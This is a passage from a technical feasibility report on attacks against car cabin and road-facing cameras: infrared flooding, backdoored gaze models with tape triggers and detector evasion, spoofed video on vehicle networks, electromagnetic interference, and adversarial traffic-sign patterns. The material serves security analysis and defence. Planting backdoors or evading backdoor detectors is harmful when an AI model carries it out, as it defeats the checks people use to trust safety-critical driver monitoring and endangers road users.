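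The beam would also have to stay on the face long enough to trigger a warning. Under the European rule, that means at least 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h, during which the car travels about 49 metres. An attacker at the roadside would have to follow the face through a rapidly changing angle. An attacker in a car alongside would find this easier but would still have to allow for both vehicles' movement.

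Window glass can weaken the attack further, because some car windows have coatings or tints that reflect or absorb infrared to keep the cabin cool. If a window let through 30% of the light, the attacker would need more than three times as much power for the same effect. The camera's own lamps are inside the cabin, so their light reaches the driver without passing through the window.

Flooding the lens with light would take much less precision. A camera on the steering column faces backwards, so light from a following vehicle might reach it through the rear window, past the driver's head. Designers already must handle strong stray light, since about half of the sun's energy at ground level is infrared. In *Quality-based Pulse Estimation from NIR Face Video with Application to Driver Monitoring*, Hernandez-Ortega et al. (2019) used a dashboard camera with infrared lamps in a moving car to reduce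 the effect of changing light, but they still needed a quality score to discard poor segments of video.

Successfully flooding the camera with infrared light would most likely make the driver's face unreadable and trigger a failure notice, and perhaps disable the assistance system for a while. This would be a nuisance attack, and a poor way to make an attentive driver look asleep. A beam strong enough to overpower the camera's flash might also injure the driver's eyes, a more serious harm than the false warning.

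Road-facing cameras can use an infrared-blocking filter as a simple defence against infrared light. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tests such a filter against an attack on traffic-sign recognition, and *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) assumes a target camera without one. A near-infrared cabin camera cannot use this filter because it would block the camera's own light.

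### Which attackers does infrared stop?

Infrared sensing mainly stops people who improvise. A driver who props up a phone showing a video of their face will not fool the camera, nor will a passenger with an inkjet photograph. Infrared sensing probably also stops most strangers outside the car, because aiming a light is difficult. A gift with a pattern computed for colour cameras would probably have no effect.

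A driver willing to experiment is harder to stop, because they can keep trying other printers and materials. An accessory seller is in an even stronger position, because they have to find a suitable material only once and can then supply it to customers who don't need to know anything about infrared.

Infrared sensing adds work for a thief trying to fool a face lock, who needs a likeness of a particular person that looks right in infrared. If the lock accepts a still image, a laser-printed photograph makes this easy. If the lock requires movement, the thief needs something closer to the display that Hu and colleagues built.

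Infrared sensing does not protect against a supplier who alters the software or an intruder who replaces the images after the camera has recorded them. It also does not help cars with ordinary colour cabin cameras, such as the Teslas in the reports about model heads.

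## Can a cabin camera be attacked without putting anything in front of it?

Yes, in principle an attacker can corrupt the model before the car is sold, replace images on their way from the camera to the computer, or disturb the camera's circuits with radio waves. Researchers have demonstrated all three methods, but apparently never on the cabin camera of a production car. The first method usually works only if someone wears a trigger in view of the camera, although the trigger can be an ordinary object instead of a computed pattern.

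### A backdoor in the gaze model

To train a gaze model, developers need many photographs of faces, each labeled with the direction of the person's gaze. Such data are scarce. According to *SecureGaze*, developers therefore often use unverified public collections, outsource the training or start from a model that someone else has trained. Each practice gives an outsider a chance to plant a backdoor. The attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the training images and changes their labels to one chosen direction. The finished model then reports that direction whenever an image contains the trigger.

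The researchers tested this with a piece of white tape. They pasted a white square onto faces from a large collection of phone-camera images, trained a model on the edited images and set the target direction to zero degrees horizontally and vertically. Four people then sat at a desk in front of a webcam and followed a red square as it jumped between the corners of a 24-inch monitor.

| Participant | Average distance from the target with tape | Average distance from the target without tape |
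|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71° | 17.1° |
| 2 | 1.07° | 18.9° |
| 3 | 0.98° | 11.2° |
| 4 | 1.17° | 9.77° |

The participants were looking at the corners of the screen, so a correct estimate should be well away from the target. The figures without tape therefore do not mean that the model was inaccurate. With the tape on, the estimates clustered around the target wherever the person looked.

To hide phone use, a driver would need a model whose target was the road ahead. An error below 2 degrees is far smaller than necessary, because the European warning zone begins 30 degrees below eye level. The patch that Xu and colleagues computed for unmodified models missed its target by about 10 degrees.

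It is uncertain how well the result would carry over to a car. The participants only had to look around a monitor, whereas a driver reading a phone in their lap looks much further down. The experiment also used a webcam rather than a near-infrared cabin camera. To attack a near-infrared camera, the attacker would have to choose a trigger that stands out in infrared and probably poison infrared training images. A supplier that trains only on its own infrared recordings would give outsiders fewer opportunities to poison its training data than one that downloads public data.

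Someone must still wear the trigger in the car. A driver who knows about the backdoor can do this easily, and a particular pair of glasses would be less conspicuous than tape. A third party would have to get the victim to wear it. *SecureGaze* suggests that scars, freckles or skin tone could also serve as triggers, but does not test this. With such a trigger, nobody would have to bring anything into the car, but the model would misjudge every driver with that feature, and the attacker could not choose when.

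Checking the labels in the training data may not reveal the attack. In one variant, the attacker adds the trigger only to images of people who are already looking close to the target direction, so the labels remain nearly correct. In tests of this variant on stored images, the estimates were still off the target by an average of only 0.72 degrees in one collection and 2.45 degrees in the other.

Researchers have also studied poisoned training data in models that perceive the road. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes how poisoned training images plant backdoors in lane-detection models. *BadDreamer* (2026) considers a developer who adapts an existing driving model using video that an attacker has partly poisoned. It assumes that the developer mainly checks performance on clean data and does not search exhaustively for rare triggers.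 A backdoored cabin model would also pass a check on clean data.

### Why detectors for classifiers fail

Many backdoor detectors search, for each of a classifier's classes in turn, for the smallest change that would move every test image into that class. If one class needs an unusually small change, the model probably contains a shortcut that someone planted. A model with 17 classes of driver behaviour requires 17 searches.

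A gaze model has no such list, because its output can be any direction. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier paper by the same group, makes the same point. A defender could divide the range into a grid, but one-degree steps covering 90 degrees horizontally and vertically would give 8,100 cells. At 12 minutes per search, checking them all would take more than two months. A coarser grid would be faster but might miss the target.

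The two kinds of model also differ internally. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so a few compromised units can decide the result whatever the others do. Some defences look for those units and remove them. In a gaze model, every unit in the last internal layer contributes to the answer. If $h$ is the list of numbers that this layer produces for a face, each component of the gaze direction is, in the simplest case,

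$$g_j=\lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\alpha_j+b_j$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are fixed after training and $\alpha_j$ is the angle between $h$ and $w_j$. If the trigger makes the model report the same direction for everyone, these angles should hardly vary from face to face. In four backdoored models, the variance of the angles with the trigger was only 3% to 5% of the variance without it.

*SecureGaze* uses this pattern to look for a backdoor without guessing its target. A small network learns to alter clean face images so that the model gives nearly the same answer for all of them, whatever that answer is. The search minimises

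$$\lambda_1 V+\lambda_2 R+D$$

where $V$ is the variance of the model's answers, $R$ is the ratio of the angle variances, $D$ is the average change to the images, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. In early trials, the search simply smeared the eyes, which makes any gaze model give similar answers. The researchers therefore limited changes to the pixels that most affect the output. If a small change is still enough to make the answers agree, the detector classifies the model as backdoored.

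The detector was tested on 200 backdoored and 40 clean models, using two image collections. Average accuracy was 92.5% on one collection and 94.5% on the other. The detector caught 199 of the 200 backdoored models but flagged five of the 40 clean ones. Two detectors adapted from classifiers did little better than chance at best.

False alarms matter because most models are presumably clean. If one supplied model in 100 had a backdoor, the detector would flag about 13 at these rates, and only one of those would be backdoored. That may be acceptable for a check that takes 12 minutes and runs once before the model goes into cars. The researchers could also repair a model in about 100 seconds by training it further on the altered images with correct labels. After this repair, the tape model's estimates for people wearing tape were again 7.6 to 16.6 degrees from the target.

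An attacker who knows the detector can try to evade it. When the researchers trained backdoored models to keep the angles varied, detection accuracy fell from 92.5% to 67.5%. If the detector still misjudged the same three of 20 clean models, it missed half of the backdoored ones. The attack also became weaker, with the estimated gaze landing an average of 10.8 degrees from the target instead of 1.5, and the researchers consider it ineffective at that distance. It might still work in a car, because an estimate 11 degrees from straight ahead is outside the European warning zone. However, the images showed laptop users whose gaze was typically only about 15 degrees from the target to begin with, so the result does not show that the model would report a road-facing gaze for someone looking into their lap.

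The detection figures come from tests in which software added the triggers to stored images, and the researchers warn that a large trigger may escape the fixed threshold. The defender also needs access to the model's internal layers and a set of clean, correctly labelled images. A carmaker that buys driver monitoring as a sealed unit may have neither, and would then have to rely on the supplier to run the check.

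### False images between camera and computer

An intruder who can replace the camera's images does not need a trigger or a flaw in the model. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* demonstrated this on an experimental Kia Niro with an added front camera that sent images to a computer over Ethernet. The study assumes that the attacker has already taken over another control unit on the same network, and that the camera and computer neither encrypt the images nor verify their source.

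The researchers inserted false images of stop signs and red lights into the video stream. They could replace a whole frame, a horizontal strip or only the area containing the sign. An object-detection model, used in place of the car's own software, recognised the signs, but the researchers did not make the car stop.

They then tried to detect the false images. Some detectors checked the numbering and timing of the frames, while others looked for repeated images or sudden changes in colour and movement. These checks caught a crude attack that replaced whole frames. But when the attacker changed only the area around the sign, the detectors that examined colour and movement did no better than guessing on a large public collection of driving videos.

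A more effective defence randomly changes the width of each frame by a few pixels. An attacker who prepares a false image for the wrong width produces a slanted sign in the wrong colours, which the detection model does not recognise. The best attack against this defence displayed a recognisable stop sign for 0.2 seconds, with a 0.2% chance of success, whereas stopping the car would take about 2.5 seconds. This result assumes that the attacker can neither read the commands that set the width nor rebuild each image in real time.

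A cabin camera would be an easier target for replayed video than a road-facing camera. The view from a moving car changes constantly, so an old road image soon looks out of place. A driver-monitoring camera usually sees the same person in the same seat, so an intruder could record a few minutes of attentive driving and play the footage back later. It would show the right face in real infrared light, with natural blinks. A check for repeated frames would catch a frozen picture but might not catch a long recording.

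Varying the frame width would also protect some cabin systems less well. Stopping a car with a false sign requires an unbroken run of successful frames, but a single convincing frame could reset the 20-frame count in Ahsani and Khalaj's prototype. With eight possible widths, the chance that at least one of 20 false patches has the right width is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{20}\approx0.93$$

The trick should not work against the European timer, which tolerates short interruptions. The distorted frames might also make the software report that it cannot find a face.

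All this requires a cabin camera that shares a network with something the intruder can reach, and many probably do not. The test car's camera used GigE Vision, a protocol for sending video over Ethernet. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on vehicle camera systems, describes a different design as typical. The sensor sends its data through a standard camera interface called CSI-2, and for longer distances the signal often travels over a coaxial cable in a proprietary format. If that cable connects the camera directly to its computer, an intruder elsewhere on the car's network cannot see the images. Kühr and colleagues do not say which design cabin cameras use, so finding out requires taking apart individual models.

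An attacker could tap the direct cable instead, but would need physical access. Kühr and colleagues give an attack on such a link their lowest risk score because it requires several experts, multiple pieces of custom equipment and a position within 10 centimetres. A remote intruder would do better to take over the computer that receives the images, and could then change its output about the driver without producing any false images.

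### Interference with the camera's circuits

The wires inside a camera can act as small antennas. A nearby transmitter can induce voltages in them and corrupt the image data, even though the lens has a clear view. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) explains how this produces coloured stripes. A colour sensor sends its image row by row, and its filters alternate between blue-green and green-red rows. If interference damages a row, the processor may discard it and move the next one up. The processor then reads the colours in the wrong order until another row goes missing. If many rows disappear, parts of two successive frames can end up in one picture.

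Jiang and colleagues produced these faults in eight off-the-shelf camera systems in their original casings, from up to 30 centimetres away. A single stripe could make the software miss objects or faces, detect false ones or misclassify real ones. The attacks succeeded up to 98.5% of the time against object detectors and up to 80.4% against face detectors. The researchers also built a small version of the transmitter for less than $40. They could control the position, width and number of the stripes, but most of their attacks were not designed to cause a particular error.

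Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, later produced a subtler effect, adding translucent coloured bands to the image without losing any rows. They placed an antenna about 5 centimetres from the cable of a small hobbyist camera that was filming street scenes on a screen. One object detector's recall, the share of real objects it found, fell from 72% to 51%, while another's fell only from 74% to 73%.

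Electromagnetic signal injection has a short range. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, used a 3-watt signal and saw no stripes once the antenna was 20 centimetres from the sensor. They attribute the decline to the inverse-square law. By that law, a transmitter 2 metres away would need 4,800 watts to match 3 watts at 5 centimetres. A directional antenna would reduce this figure, but the car's metal body would probably raise it. A practical attacker would therefore have to hide the device in the trim close to the camera, which would leave the lens unobstructed but still require someone to put an object in the cabin.

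None of these experiments involved a cabin camera. Apart from tests on hobbyist cameras, researchers have relied on simulation. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (*Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems*, 2024) simulated the stripes for several tasks, including face recognition, and recovered up to 91% of performance by training models on the simulated images. Liao, Yan and colleagues (*Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*) also used simulation, on 10,000 road images, because real tests are costly and complicated.

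Most driver-monitoring cameras are monochrome, which should weaken the attack. They have no alternating colour filters, so a missing row shifts the rest of the image up by one row without scrambling its colours. Losing many rows could still matter. In the earlier eyelid example, removing six of the nine rows between the lids would make the open eye look closed. But to trigger a sleep alarm, the attacker would have to remove the right rows in frame after frame for several seconds, without seeing the image and while the driver's head moved. A colour cabin camera such as Tesla's is closer to the cameras in the experiments.

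An attacker can control the image more precisely if the camera has an older type of sensor, the charge-coupled device (CCD). Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GhostShot*, injected grey and coloured pictures of their choice into 15 CCD cameras, which would in principle allow an attacker to draw a false face. But a cabin camera is much more likely to have a CMOS sensor, the type that Jiang and colleagues attacked. CMOS sensors dominate consumer products, while CCD sensors are now mainly used in professional and scientific equipment.

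Like flooding the lens with infrared light, interference would probably make the face unreadable. This makes it a poor form of evasion for a driver and better suited to a nuisance attack by a third party.

Carmakers test electronics for accidental interference, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that cameras can pass those tests and still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack. Many image sensors have permanently covered pixels for measuring electrical noise. The detector they propose checks these pixels for unusual values, which suggest interference because no light reaches them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of attacked and normal frames, the detector scored between 0.98 and 0.996 on four sensors. The researchers could not read the built-in covered pixels, so they covered ordinary ones for the test.

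### Skill, cost, reach and discovery

The studies give a price only for the interference device, so the other costs in the table are estimates based on the access and work each attack requires.

| | Backdoored model | False images on the network | Electromagnetic interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Training data, or the model before sale; a trigger in the car | A compromised unit that can reach the image stream | A device within about 30 cm of the camera |
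| Skill | Machine learning; none for the person wearing the trigger | Breaking into a vehicle and knowing its video protocol | Radio electronics and practice on the same camera |
| Cost | Low for an insider, high for anyone else | Mainly the labour of finding a way in | Under $40 for a prototype, plus development equipment |
| Cars reached | Every car with the model | One per intrusion, or many if they share a remotely accessible flaw | One per device |
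| Chance of discovery | Low in ordinary tests, high with a suitable detector | High for crude fakes, lower for a replay or small patch | High, because the image breaks up and the device stays behind |
| Closest test to a cabin camera | Four people at a desk with a webcam | Front camera on an experimental car | Face detectors on off-the-shelf cameras |

The backdoor has by far the greatest reach, but using it widely makes it easier to find. Suppose an insider plants one and sells the matching glasses to drivers who want to use their phones. Every buyer knows the glasses work, and an investigator can buy a pair and test them against ordinary frames. Once the supplier identifies the trigger, it can retrain the model and send the fix to every car that accepts software updates. A backdoor that only a few people know about could last much longer, but it would affect only the drivers who wear the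 trigger.

A network intruder faces a similar problem if many cars share the same flaw, because one software update can close it. Vulnerability to interference is harder to fix with an update because it lies in the wiring and electronics. Software could still detect the attack if it can read the sensor's covered pixels.

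## How feasible are attacks on the cameras that watch the road?

Anyone who can reach a roadside can put a deceptive pattern in front of passing cars, and researchers have fooled the sign recognition of production cars this way. But most attempts fail. When one team tried three published attacks on four popular car models, 28 of 30 combinations failed every time. The experiments that made a whole vehicle stop or turn used simulators and scale-model cars.

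### From stickers to a real car

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed black and white stickers to make a model classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They shaped the stickers like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs. To find the best positions, they first ran a program that could alter any part of the sign but was penalised for altering many pixels. The changes gathered where the model was most sensitive, so they put the stickers there.

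The model misread the sign in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. Stickers worked against a second model in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames.

Eykholt and colleagues built both models themselves instead of taking them from a car, and could inspect their parameters, so these were white-box attacks. Both models were classifiers, which name the sign in an image, whereas a car's software must first find the sign in a wide scene. Another team had reported that the detection models of the time resisted altered signs, although Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to one of those models.

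Two years later, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International, a car-electronics supplier, tested altered speed-limit signs on a production car (*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, 2019). They could see only the final output of the car's recognition model, so they designed the signs using their own models. They limited the changes to shades of grey, which can pass for wear or sun damage. They then showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from many angles and ran the photographs through a different model. About 100 candidates fooled that model in more than 90% of the views. The researchers chose a smaller set by hand, printed the signs at full size and drove past them on a test track in Israel at 30 to 70 km/h.

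About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those did so on almost every lap. The printed signs had already passed a strict selection, so an altered sign picked at random would probably do worse. The figure is still relevant to a patient attacker, who could make the same selection at home without going near a car.

The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. Morgulis and colleagues counted it as a success when the recognition system froze for about a minute and as a failure when the car did not react to the sign, although no reaction is what an attacker trying to hide a speed limit would want.

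### Thirty combinations on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks, which aim to stop a car from detecting a real sign. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, each from one of the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, without revealing which four they used.

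Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave the researchers five functions to attack. They computed patterns with three published methods, using two substitute models for each. This made 30 combinations of function, method and model, and they tested each one in three drives past the sign.

| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
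|---|---|---|
| RP2, the method behind the 2017 stickers | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks targeted the stop-sign function of the same car. Two of the six patterns hid the sign from it in all three runs, and the other four never did. One of the successful patterns came from RP2, the method with the lowest transfer rate in the original research, so a production system can be easier to fool than the academic models. No pattern worked against the same car's speed-limit function. FTE had fooled an unnamed production car in its inventors' own test but did not fool any of these four cars.

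The failures probably don't come from poor copies of the attacks. None of the inventors had published their code, so Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks. On the models used in the original papers, the rebuilt versions of RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB performed better.

Three runs are too few to measure the success rate of any single combination. At 95% confidence, a pattern that fails all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, and one that succeeds in all three could have a rate as low as 37%. More runs would have been hard to compare, because the tests already took over two hours per car and the daylight would have changed. The overall result is much firmer, since 84 runs across 28 combinations produced no successes.

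Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected the cars were storing signs after detecting them. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored in every trial. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's location.

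All three cars that recognised speed limits displayed a new limit only as they passed the sign. This makes sense for drivers, because the limit applies only beyond the sign.

Memory affects hiding attacks and appearing attacks, which create a false sign, in opposite ways. To hide a sign, the pattern has to work at every moment when the car could store it. A false sign has to work only once. If the moments are independent, the chances of success are

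$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j),\qquad m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

where $h_j$ is the chance that the real sign stays hidden at moment $j$ and $a_j$ the chance that the car detects the false one. The number of moments, $m$, depends on the distance $d$ at which the car can first detect a sign, its speed $v$ and the shortest time $t$ it needs to store one.

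Suppose an approach contains 20 such moments. A pattern that hides the sign with a 90% chance at each moment succeeds overall with a chance of

$$0.9^{20}\approx0.12$$

while a false sign with only a 5% chance at each moment succeeds with a chance of

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$$

The pattern that looks far weaker in a frame-by-frame test is therefore about five times as likely to fool the car. The driver-monitoring prototype by Ahsani and Khalaj has the opposite weakness, because one low-scoring frame in every twenty is enough to suppress its alarm.

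The success of these attacks depends heavily on the car's speed. Wang and colleagues ran their tests in a rooftop car park with a 5 mph limit. If a car detects signs from 45 metres and needs one second to store them, it has about 20 chances to store a sign at that speed, but only three or four at 30 mph. At the higher speed, the 90% pattern would succeed about 70% of the time and the false sign about 16%. The slow tests may therefore have made hiding look harder than it would be in traffic. But one second was the shortest display the researchers tried, and some cars may store a sign faster. If a car needs only one frame and processes 20 a second, it has 67 chances at 30 mph, and the hiding attack would almost never succeed.

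The moments are not independent either, because the print, the light and the car's model stay the same throughout an approach. If every moment succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would still have a 90% chance of success and the false sign a 5% chance. The results on the cars suggest strong dependence, since each pattern worked in all three runs or in none.

Memory also does not explain all the failed attacks. The one car without memory resisted all six stop-sign patterns, and the function that two patterns fooled was in a car with memory. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor. Poor transfer from the substitute models to the cars' own software probably explains much of the rest.

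The researchers also estimated the effect of memory on attacks against academic models. They printed the patterns, measured them outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres and calculated the results for speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The figures for SIB, which can both hide a stop sign and create a false one, illustrate the difference:

| Attacker's knowledge | Sign hidden, average per frame | Sign hidden, allowing for memory | False sign, allowing for memory |
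|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% | 87.6% |
| Transfer to other models | 38.9% | 12.4% | 64.2% |

An attack's average success rate can conceal a range of distances at which it usually fails. White-box RP2 hid the sign in at least 99.9% of frames from beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% when Wang and colleagues accounted for the system's memory of signs it had already detected.

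They did not try false signs on the four cars, so the overall rate of 6.67% does not cover the attack that memory should make easier. They also did not test patterns that make a car read one sign as another, like those of Morgulis and colleagues. The outcome of that attack would depend on whether a car keeps its first reading or replaces it with a later one. If the car replaces it, a false speed limit would have to work during the last few metres before the sign.

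### Infrared patterns on signs

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* describes an attack that is less conspicuous than a sticker. A small infrared lamp shines through a printed film and casts a pattern onto the road sign. The pattern is invisible to people, but a camera without an infrared filter records it as patches of altered colour. The equipment costs less than $50 and takes tens of seconds to set up, whereas earlier methods used lasers costing thousands of dollars or projectors costing tens of thousands.

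The researchers drove a camera past the signs at 10 and 30 km/h. The attack succeeded in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames, depending on its goal. At 30 km/h, it made a speed limit look like a lower one in 98% of frames and hid a sign in 85.7%. The hidden sign was still detectable in about one frame in seven, which might be enough for a car that stores detections from earlier frames.

The attack needs dim surroundings. The light on the signs averaged about 1,000 lux, compared with 25,000 to 30,000 lux in the sunny rooftop tests, so the attack is suited to dusk, heavy cloud or a covered car park. The lamp also has to stay about two metres from the sign, where someone may find it.

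All the target models were academic. The program that designed the patterns needed a model's output probabilities, which production cars do not show the driver, so an attack on one would probably have to use patterns computed on a different model. In digital tests, patterns computed on one classifier fooled another 56% to 77% of the time, and patterns that hid signs transferred between two detection models about 93% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of how the infrared patterns would perform on production cars, because FTE's transfer rate of 89.8% did not help it against the production cars.

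The attack requires an unfiltered camera, but according to the paper, many manufacturers leave the filter out because it weakens vision in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect. The researchers informed Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and two sensor makers but did not test those companies' recognition software.

### Stopping and steering simulated cars

Misreading a sign does not necessarily change how a car moves. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* and argue that a sensor error matters only if it persists through later steps, including comparison with other sensors and path planning. Some steps can strengthen an error. They class an attack as intermittent if it works in fewer than 90% of frames, but object tracking can fill the gaps and make its effect continuous.

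Researchers measure an attack's effect on a vehicle's movement with closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle acts on what its camera records, changing what the camera records next. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on three driving agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A driving agent is the software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking commands. The attacker in these tests knows the parameters of the agent's vision model and places one fixed patch at a public location, such as on the road surface.

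Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three agents. For one agent, TCP, the researchers repeated the test three times with the same result. A patch of random noise did not stop the car, so the effect depended on the computed pattern and not just on having an unusual object on the road. A patch computed without allowing for the simulator's lighting also failed. The researchers had switched off lighting effects on the patches to make the colours more predictable, which removed a difficulty that a real road would present.

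Steering was much harder to attack. On a straight road, a patch made TCP's model predict a path to the left, but the car stayed in its lane. If the predicted path points too far from the next navigation target, a rule in TCP makes the car steer towards the target instead. When the researchers disabled this rule, the attack worked. Against another agent, NEAT, the patch failed even without the rule, probably because the controller that turns the predicted path into steering commands corrected the error. Wong and colleagues calculate that navigation rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

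A moving attacker may also be able to gradually divert a self-driving car to a chosen place. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated this attack using a car with a rear-mounted screen, driving about 12 metres ahead of the victim. Before the trip, the attacker computes a set of patterns, each meant to make the victim steer by a certain angle. During the trip, a rear-facing camera monitors the victim's position, and the system displays whichever pattern best corrects its course.

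The attack diverted the victim on 34 of 39 routes with each of two agents, one of which was TCP. It succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one junction and 20 of 26 on routes with three. In a separate test on one route, the victim followed the attacker all the way in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. The three failures happened in heavy rain, which blurred the pattern, and in low sun, when reflections changed the pattern's colours.

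These results seem to conflict with those of Wong and colleagues, who could not steer TCP until they disabled its rule. A screen that stays in view and repeatedly corrects the victim could succeed with small changes where a single patch on the road could not. The two teams also used different releases of the simulator and may have used versions of TCP with different rules. Sun and colleagues do not discuss the rule, so it is unclear which difference explains the results.

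The paper also reports no runs in which the lead car drove the same routes with a blank screen. Without this comparison, it is hard to know how much of the diversion came from the patterns and how much from the victim's tendency to follow the vehicle ahead.

### Tests on model cars

Sun and colleagues also tested their patterns indoors on a model car, using a phone as the lead car's screen. The model car's software was set to drive straight. In one room, a "left" pattern turned its steering by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left, and a "right" pattern turned it 13.1 degrees to the right. This confirms that a real camera can pick up the patterns from a real screen, but not that the attack can divert a car to a chosen destination, because the model car wasn't following a route.

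*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) compares five types of attack on two small research vehicles moving at 1 to 2 metres a second. Four of the five require the attacker to have already broken into the vehicle's software or network, so they are not roadside attacks. For the fifth, the researchers projected false lane lines onto the track. The vehicle's steering deviated strongly but its processing speed hardly changed, so a monitor that checks only for slow processing would miss the attack.

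The small vehicles were easy targets because they had only a single camera and no other sensor to check its readings against. The projection lasted eight seconds, and the vehicles travelled at most 16 metres in that time. A car at 30 mph would cover more than 100 metres, so the attacker would need a much larger projection to mislead it for as long.

The next table separates the studies by what they tested.

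| Study | Pattern and camera | Target software | Response measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Real | Academic | Sign classification |
| Morgulis and colleagues | Real | Production car | Recognised speed limit |
| Wang and colleagues, car tests | Real | Four production cars | Displayed sign |
| *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks* | Real | Academic | Sign classification and detection |
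| Wong and colleagues | Simulated | Academic | Movement of a simulated car |
| Sun and colleagues, main test | Simulated | Academic | Route of a simulated car |
| Sun and colleagues, indoor test | Real | Academic | Steering of a model car |
| Nguyen and colleagues, projection | Real | Academic | Steering of a small vehicle |

None of these studies made a production car brake, accelerate or change direction. Morgulis and colleagues mention a limited example from Tencent's Keen Security Lab, which switched on a Tesla's automatic wipers by displaying noise on a screen in front of the car. The lab also found that stickers on the road could make the car's software detect a false lane. Morgulis and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated this in real driving conditions.

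### What access does a roadside attacker need?

A roadside attacker needs a place in public view and enough time to attach something there. Eykholt and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who can change the objects around a vehicle but cannot control its systems. The attacker does not have to enter the car, know its owner or persuade anyone to wear a cap. The attacker is also harder to identify than a valet or mechanic who tampers with a cabin, because thousands of people may pass a road sign but few have access to the cabin.

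The pattern is in each car's camera view only briefly. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 45 metres before a sign in about 3.4 seconds, and the attacker cannot adjust a printed pattern in that time. The attacker may not learn whether the pattern worked, because a car that misses a sign may look no different from the outside.

Attackers can, however, rehearse on a rented car of the target model and read each result from the dashboard. The rooftop tests gave the same results on every run, so a few passes might be enough to find a promising pattern. Rehearsal is more useful here than for an attack inside a cabin, because stop signs look much more alike than drivers do.

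The pattern can also stay in place for days and reach many cars. If 5,000 cars pass a sign each day and the pattern fools the software in 1% of them, a single print would reach 50 vulnerable cars a day, or 350 a week. However, a supervising driver can still read the real sign and ignore the car's mistake.

Attacking a chosen person takes much more effort. A pattern on a sign affects every vulnerable car that passes, and the attacker cannot be sure that the intended victim will drive by. The diversion that Sun and colleagues simulated can target a specific person, but the attacker needs a driving model similar to the victim's and a second vehicle with a large screen, which must stay directly ahead of the victim's car for the whole route. It can also divert only one car at a time. The most likely victim is a passenger in a driverless taxi in an unfamiliar city, who might not notice a wrong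 turn.

A lack of motive makes roadside attacks less likely, as it does attacks by a malicious accessory seller. No customer would pay to have a stop sign hidden from strangers' cars, so most plausible attackers are vandals, saboteurs or people with a grievance against a manufacturer. They risk being seen while they attach the pattern, and the road authority can remove it as soon as someone reports it. An infrared pattern would attract fewer reports because drivers cannot see it, but the lamp that produces it would remain beside the road as evidence.

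## How do cabin and road-scene attacks compare when scored by the same method?

Under a scoring method that carmakers use for security risks, a driver with a bought model head has by far the easiest attack. A driver with a computed patch and a vandal with a patterned traffic sign score almost the same. A stranger trying to fool someone else's cabin camera has the hardest attack. This order stays the same under several changes to the scoring rules, but the method does not account for how often an attack works.

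### Five factors and a total

The method is part of ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity released in August 2021. Engineers who follow it list the ways someone could attack a component, then rate the feasibility and impact of each attack. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes three approaches to rating feasibility. The most detailed adds up points for five factors.

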